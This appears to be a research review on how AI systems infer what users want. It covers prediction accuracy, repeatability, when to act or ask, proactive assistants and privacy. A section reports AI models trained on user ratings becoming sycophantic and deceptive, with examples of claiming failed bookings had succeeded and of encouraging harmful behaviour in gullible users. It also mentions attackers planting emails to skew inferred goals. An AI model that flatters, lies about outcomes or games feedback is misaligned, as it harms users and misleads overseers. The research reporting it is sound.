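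The best correlation is three times the one Peng and colleagues reported, and Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest this is because the German survey contains more information about what makes people different. The test questions probably matter too. They were a random fifth of the questions in the same survey, and many concerned jobs, housing and migration. A model that has someone's answers to dozens of questions about moving to Germany can often work out the answer to another. Peng and colleagues asked people to react to new situations, and predicting those reactions is closer to predicting an intention.

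### When the model describes the typical person

An LLM can be right about someone without using any evidence about them. In the twin studies by Peng and colleagues, a model could achieve almost the same accuracy with no information about the person, because it could get close to most answers by giving the kind of answer people usually give.

The lamp shopper shows why this matters. Suppose that of the shoppers who check a delivery charge twice and leave, 80% find it too expensive and 20% are waiting for payday. The shopper also sets a reminder for the end of the month, which people waiting for payday do ten times as often. The probability that she is waiting for payday should then rise to

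(0.20 × 10) ÷ (0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.71

A model that ignored the reminder and wrote "put off by the delivery charge" every time would still be right about 80% of such shoppers. Its explanation would sound sensible and might even mention the reminder. But the model would be wrong about most of the people who set one, and the shop would offer them free delivery they didn't need.

Average accuracy hides this kind of error, so researchers need to look at the people who differ from the norm. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted their questions by how well a model could answer them with no information about the person. Giving the model full information instead of just demographic facts raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of the questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. The hard questions were mainly those on which people's answers differed from the most common one.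 The model therefore used the personal data on the hard questions, but a test made up mostly of easy questions would barely have shown this.

Twins often stay too close to the typical answer even when they have plenty of data. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers suspect that the underlying LLM pulls every twin's answers towards its own. In the German study, however, the answers from Qwen 3 varied about as much as people's.

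The LLM's idea of a typical person can also be wrong. The twins in the 19 studies were more likely than the people they represented to believe that others can be trusted. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They tended to know the correct answer to factual questions, which makes them poor models of anyone who is confused about a delivery table. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

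This uneven accuracy could also affect readings of behaviour. People who move around more are usually less depressed, but Adler and colleagues found the opposite among the poorest people in their phone study. An LLM that uses general knowledge to interpret phone data may have learned only the more familiar pattern.

A simple way to check whether a model uses the evidence is to remove it. *BehaviorBench* did this, and accuracy fell by around 20 percentage points. Researchers could also swap in another person's record and see whether the description changes. If a General User Model wrote much the same things about two people with different jobs and friends, its descriptions would be based on its training data rather than on their records.

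### Would the model say the same thing twice?

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same record can produce different readings. Readings that change when the person hasn't can't be a reliable guide to that person's state. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) tested how often this happens, using 15 calls to a Polish call centre divided into 552 segments. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each processed the recordings and transcripts four times, scoring the segments on 213 measures of things such as emotion, engagement and intention.

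The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is close to 1 when scores vary between segments but barely vary between runs on the same segment, and close to 0 when they vary as much between runs as between segments. The researchers rated repeatability "excellent" if the ICC was at least 0.90.

Only 31 of the 213 measures, or about 15%, had excellent repeatability in all three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 126 excellent measures, GPT-4o audio had 88 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 46. A company that tests a measure on one model therefore can't assume it will stay repeatable on another. Upgrading from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash improved repeatability overall, but reduced it on the measures meant for adapting to a caller's personal style.

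Simple measures, such as word counts, tended to be the most repeatable. Measures of emotion were often unstable, and only 4 of the 63 that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced had excellent repeatability. All eight of its measures of the caller's intention reached that level, perhaps because people who ring a call centre usually say what they want.

Averaging several runs makes scores more repeatable. For k runs,

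ICC of the average = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

A measure with an ICC of 0.70 on one run would reach 0.90 if a company averaged four runs. This averaging raised the number of measures that were excellent in all three models from 31 to 89. Running the model four times is practical for studying old calls, but it quadruples the cost and could cause delays during a live conversation.

The models often disagreed with one another, even when each gave consistent ratings across runs. Only nine of the 31 measures that were repeatable on a single run had nearly identical values in all three models, as did 19 of the 89 that were repeatable after averaging. One model might consistently rate a caller's engagement at 8 and another at 5, and averaging more runs wouldn't show which was closer to the truth.

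Krzemińska and colleagues didn't ask the callers how they felt, so their tests showed whether the ratings agreed, not whether they were correct. If all three models rated a loud but cheerful caller as angry every time, the measure would still pass all their tests.

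## What should an AI system do with an uncertain reading of its user?

An assistant that has guessed what someone wants can act on the guess, ask about it, or wait. The best choice depends on how confident the assistant is, how much harm a mistake would do, how much a question would disturb the person, and what the person would lose if the assistant did nothing.

### When to act, ask or wait

Suppose an assistant is 80% confident that the lamp shopper is waiting for payday and will want the lamp then. It could put a link to the lamp in her calendar, or it could order the lamp. If p is the probability that the guess is right, the expected costs are

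cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a wrong action

cost of asking = cost of the interruption

cost of waiting = p × cost of going without the help

The table measures everything in minutes of her time. It assumes that a question takes her half a minute and that she answers it correctly.

| | Calendar link | Ordering the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action | 1 | 60 |
| Cost of going without the help | 3 | 5 |
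| Expected cost of acting | 0.2 | 12 |
| Expected cost of asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 2.4 | 4 |

Suppose an AI assistant is 80% confident that its user wants a link added, and equally confident that she wants a lamp ordered. She can delete an unwanted link in a minute, but returning an unwanted lamp takes an hour, so the assistant should add the link without asking and ask before it orders the lamp. If she is in a job interview, where an interruption might do as much harm as losing 20 minutes, the assistant should wait before asking about the lamp.

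Acting beats asking when

p > 1 − (cost of the interruption ÷ cost of a wrong action)

This gives a threshold of 50% for the link and about 99% for the order. A system that overstates its confidence can pass the higher threshold when it should ask. If an assistant reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, ordering without asking loses an average of 3 minutes, six times as much as asking. This overconfidence is also easy to miss, because an assistant that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 guesses in a row right. Scores as weakly informative as those in Shaikh and colleagues' system would be a poor basis for spending someone's money.

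Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by making mistakes easier to correct. An assistant that fills in an order form but leaves the shopper to submit it still saves her most of the effort, and she can reject a wrong guess by closing the page.

### How well do proactive assistants do?

A proactive assistant offers help that nobody has asked for, or deals with needs that a request leaves out. *π-Bench* (2026) tests the second with 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each task starts with a short request and has several unstated needs, such as a file format that the user chose in an earlier session. The assistant gets credit for meeting a need unprompted or asking a targeted question about it. If it does neither, the simulated user eventually states the need, and the assistant gets no credit.

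Nine models earned credit for between 43% (Kimi K2.5) and 67% (GPT-5.4) of the unstated needs. The benchmark scored the finished work separately, and the two scores often differed. Kimi K2.5 met 62% of the requirements for the finished work, close to the average, because it did reasonably well once the user had spelled everything out. On tasks that involved handing over legal matters, the models met 84% of these requirements but dealt with only 38% of the unstated needs.

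When the researchers removed earlier sessions for three of the models, the share of unstated needs that those models dealt with fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while their score for finished work fell by 2.5.

Because acting and asking earn equal credit, the score can't show whether a model chose sensibly between them. The researchers also made sure that an assistant could discover every need from old files or by asking, which isn't always possible in real life. GPT-5.4, which came first, also played the users and graded much of the work, though in audits, experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements. All nine models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

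Real people are harder to help at the right moment. In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and identified the moments when people turned to an AI model. They then asked other models to tell these moments from similar ones when people didn't seek AI help. Answering "yes" every time would be right about half the time. The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64% of the time. It caught 81% of the moments when people sought help but raised a false alarm at about 52% of the others.

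In the full recordings, about a quarter of events involved an AI model. At that rate, only about one in three of DeepSeek's offers would come when the person was about to ask for help. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately chose comparison moments that were easy to confuse with the moments before a request. But someone about to open a chatbot might still have resented an assistant that spoke first.

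The models were worse at predicting what kind of help people wanted. The best score was 38%, and the most common kind, looking up information, made up 35% of actual requests. If the test had the same mix, always guessing "looking up information" would have scored nearly as high. Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 57% to 74% on timing, but only from 32% to 42% on the kind of help. The same number of AI-generated examples raised its timing accuracy to just 62%. Tang and colleagues tested older models than *π-Bench* did, so the best current systems may score higher on both.

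### Asking better questions

If guessing is this unreliable, an assistant will often need to ask, and a badly chosen question wastes the person's time. Active preference learning is a set of methods for choosing questions whose answers reveal the most. The standard measure of a question's value is its information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about what she wants now − expected uncertainty after her answer

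A question with two possible answers can provide at most one bit of information, and only if both answers are equally likely. If the system is already 95% sure of the answer, the most it can expect to learn is 0.29 bits.

This calculation relies on the system's current beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study robots that learn a task from human demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from a bystander. A standard system would treat this as evidence that the demonstrator doesn't mind the mug coming close to the bystander, and would waste its first questions correcting that belief.

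The researchers' system sorts the features of the task into three groups before asking the person any questions. It keeps what it learned about the features she demonstrated carefully and treats objects such as an apple on the table as irrelevant. It discards what it had inferred about the features she neglected and starts again without assuming how much they matter to her. The questions with the greatest information gain are then mostly about the neglected features. The robot shows her two possible movements that differ in how close they come to the bystander, and she picks one.

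In simulations, this method scored 13% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11% higher after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a test with twelve people, the system learned their task better when it targeted its questions, and better still when it also identified the feature it was uncertain about. These explanations made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't significantly prefer the versions with them.

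An explanation can also focus a person's attention too narrowly. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature named in the explanation relative to everything else. The simulations had a related problem. Questions about one neglected feature taught the robot nothing about how to trade that feature off against the others, and the robot's performance eventually declined.

In the study with people, the researchers told the system which features had been neglected, so the study tested the system's questions but not its ability to identify those features. The robot also started with a short list of things that might matter. An assistant trying to work out why someone left a shop has no such list, and asking the person to choose between two options can't reveal a reason that neither option contains.

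### Letting people correct the reading

Asking the user a question deals with one uncertainty at a time. Some designs instead show users what the system has inferred about them and let them change it.

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that writes descriptions of a person's long-term goals. The person first answers twelve questions on topics such as her roles, worries and recent life changes, but doesn't list her goals. A language model then turns screenshots into single operations, groups these into actions and the actions into recurring activities, and proposes goals that the activities might serve. She can open a goal to see the evidence for it, then reword it, delete it, merge it with another or move an activity elsewhere. Later rounds of inference must be consistent with her changes.

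Tempo interpreted one researcher's messages about ethics approval and paper deadlines as an effort to build a professional community, when the researcher was just doing paperwork. Removing the community-building activity made Tempo reassign the messages to a research activity and combine two of its proposed goals.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated 80% of its goals as at least slightly accurate. Versions without the twelve answers scored about the same, at 79%. But the answers helped Tempo identify goals that reflected people's priorities rather than just what they happened to have done. Participants rated 87% of goals positively on this measure, compared with 73% without the answers. The system sometimes relied on the answers too heavily, and one participant had to point out that they weren't becoming a software engineer.

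People may not correct a wrong description even when they can. In one study, several participants accepted inferred goals without checking the evidence because the descriptions were flattering. Others knew a goal was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was, and wanted the system to offer alternatives. The study included only one editing session, so it didn't test whether corrections improved later inferences. A correction that the system never overrides could also become outdated when the person's life changes.

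Social media feeds can give people control more directly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had a language model score each post from 0 to 6 for 19 basic values like those in Epstein and colleagues' study. Users set a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the system ranks posts by

score = sum over all values of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

With a weight of 1 for caring and −0.5 for achievement, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 3 points.

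In one experiment, 141 people correctly told a feed ranked by one of their most important values from the platform's usual feed 76% of the time. In another, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight and about 62% of the time if they had changed several. For people who could adjust all 19 weights, the order of posts was almost unrelated to the platform's order (average rank correlation 0.06).

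The controls had a visible effect, but the experiments didn't measure whether people were happier with the result. Whether people can recognise a feed is a much weaker test of the controls than whether they want to keep it.

People's opinions of a system can change after they have acted on its advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate an AI model's answer straight away and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer fell 32 times and rose 8 times. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

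The study is too small to establish a general pattern. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, and its fall was only just significant (p = 0.045). The repeated surveys may have caused some of the fall, since one participant reported becoming more critical of the chatbot's praise because of them. Still, a system that learns only from first impressions would never receive the second set of ratings.

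### What goes wrong when reactions become the target

Companies can also train a model on people's reactions to teach it what users want. A thumbs-up is easy to collect and comes from the person the answer was for, but the training rewards whatever produces a thumbs-up, including flattery.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update's training had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

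OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

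OpenAI's account can't isolate the effect of the ratings because several things changed at once. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested ratings alone by repeatedly training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

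In another setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist. The researchers made some of them gullible and likely to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a sense the model had become better at reading people, because it had learned to infer who would reward bad advice, but that is different from inferring what would help them.

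The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected no problems.

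The study used simulated users and models that were small by current standards, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in real products. But it shows that a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few people.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a language model more sycophantic. In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a user's question contains a false assumption, and 20 of the model's 100 possible answers go along with it. If 5 of the 10 highest-scoring answers also go along with it, training towards high scores will make agreement more common. The paper proves that sycophancy increases when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the high-scoring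 ones. This can happen even when the comparisons come from paid raters rather than users.

Later work at Meta treats users' reactions with more caution. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained separate models to predict users' reactions, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. Their main training signal came from trained annotators. They used only two of the predicted reactions, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, and used them mainly to select training examples.

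This protects the model from noise in the data, but Meta's goal was still engagement. Seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement in week-long tests, and engagement depth rose by up to 19.4%. That doesn't show that users were better off, just as longer visits to a social media feed wouldn't.

Another approach is to predict several reactions separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work by Han and others, where training a model to win positive reactions improved its results with live users but also pushed it towards exploiting the measure. The paper's own method predicts a range of behaviours over different periods. If the model starts to exploit one of them, developers can see which one and penalise it, though they still have to decide which behaviours are good signs.

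### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write rules about how their models should interpret people. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. That reading includes the goal behind the request and standards the person wouldn't think to mention. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

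OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, also tells models to consider the intention behind the words. Much as in the lamp calculation, models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. The spec recommends a best guess for straightforward requests, with the assumptions stated where that helps, and questions when a failure would have serious consequences.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents would lead to the same behaviour in most cases. Anthropic emphasises the person's long-term wellbeing more, which gives Claude more reason to look beyond the request. It tries to limit this by telling Claude to respect people's choices and avoid paternalism. OpenAI's advice is more procedural, so it is easier to check whether a model followed it.

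Neither document guarantees that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without good tests.

### Who decides what the person wants?

One reason for an assistant to infer what users want is that it saves them effort. An assistant that asked about every file format would be hardly any help. Inference can also find goals that people would struggle to put into words. One Tempo user said the system had described goals so far in the background that they never explicitly thought or talked about them. Sapkota and colleagues argue that a system restricted to stated goals would miss these.

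The main argument against letting a system decide for itself what a user wants is that behaviour doesn't always reveal their goal, so the system has to pick one interpretation and impose it on them. It might conclude that a woman researching a move to another city wants a stable home for her family, when she wants to leave a place where she no longer belongs.

Greater accuracy would weaken this objection without removing it. Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure that a woman will accept a job offer. The expected cost of a mistake might be small, but if it accepts for her, it has taken a decision that was hers to make. The cost of acting therefore needs another term:

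cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a wrong action + cost of deciding for her

The last term doesn't shrink as p rises. It is close to zero for a calendar link but may outweigh everything else for a job offer. Much of the dispute is about the size of this term, so better predictions alone won't resolve it.

Asking users what they want doesn't fully protect their authority over their own goals. A question can suggest an answer, particularly a flattering one, and someone who faces too many questions may start agreeing without reading them. It would help if the assistant offered several possible goals with the evidence for each, and made it easy to reject them all. This would use inference to come up with possibilities, which it does well, and leave the choice to the user.

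### The price of being observed

Before the assistant decides anything, it has to have been watching the shopper to suspect that she is waiting for payday. The calculation for the lamp leaves out this drawback.

Tempo lets people pause the recording and exclude particular apps, and it deletes screenshots that contain details such as card numbers. But one participant forgot that the system was running, and people can't use the controls of a system they have forgotten. Others changed their behaviour because they knew they were being recorded. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so the system may have inferred the goals they wanted to appear to have rather than their actual goals.

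Sapkota and colleagues point out that a list of someone's goals can be more sensitive than any of the screenshots it was inferred from, because it combines weeks of behaviour into an account of that person's motives. They recommend protecting the list as carefully as a password. An attacker might also try to change the list, for instance by sending emails that make the system draw false conclusions.

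Other designs collect or keep less. Tang and colleagues let volunteers review their recordings and delete any screenshot without giving a reason. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing records on the person's own computer and asked permission each time they wanted to see some, showing exactly which period the request covered. These safeguards suit study volunteers, who have time to look through their records, but customers may just click "allow".

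Asking users what they intend usually requires much less information about them than inferring it. A shop can ask a shopper in one message whether she is waiting for payday, and she is free to ignore it. An assistant that tries to infer the answer may need to read her email.
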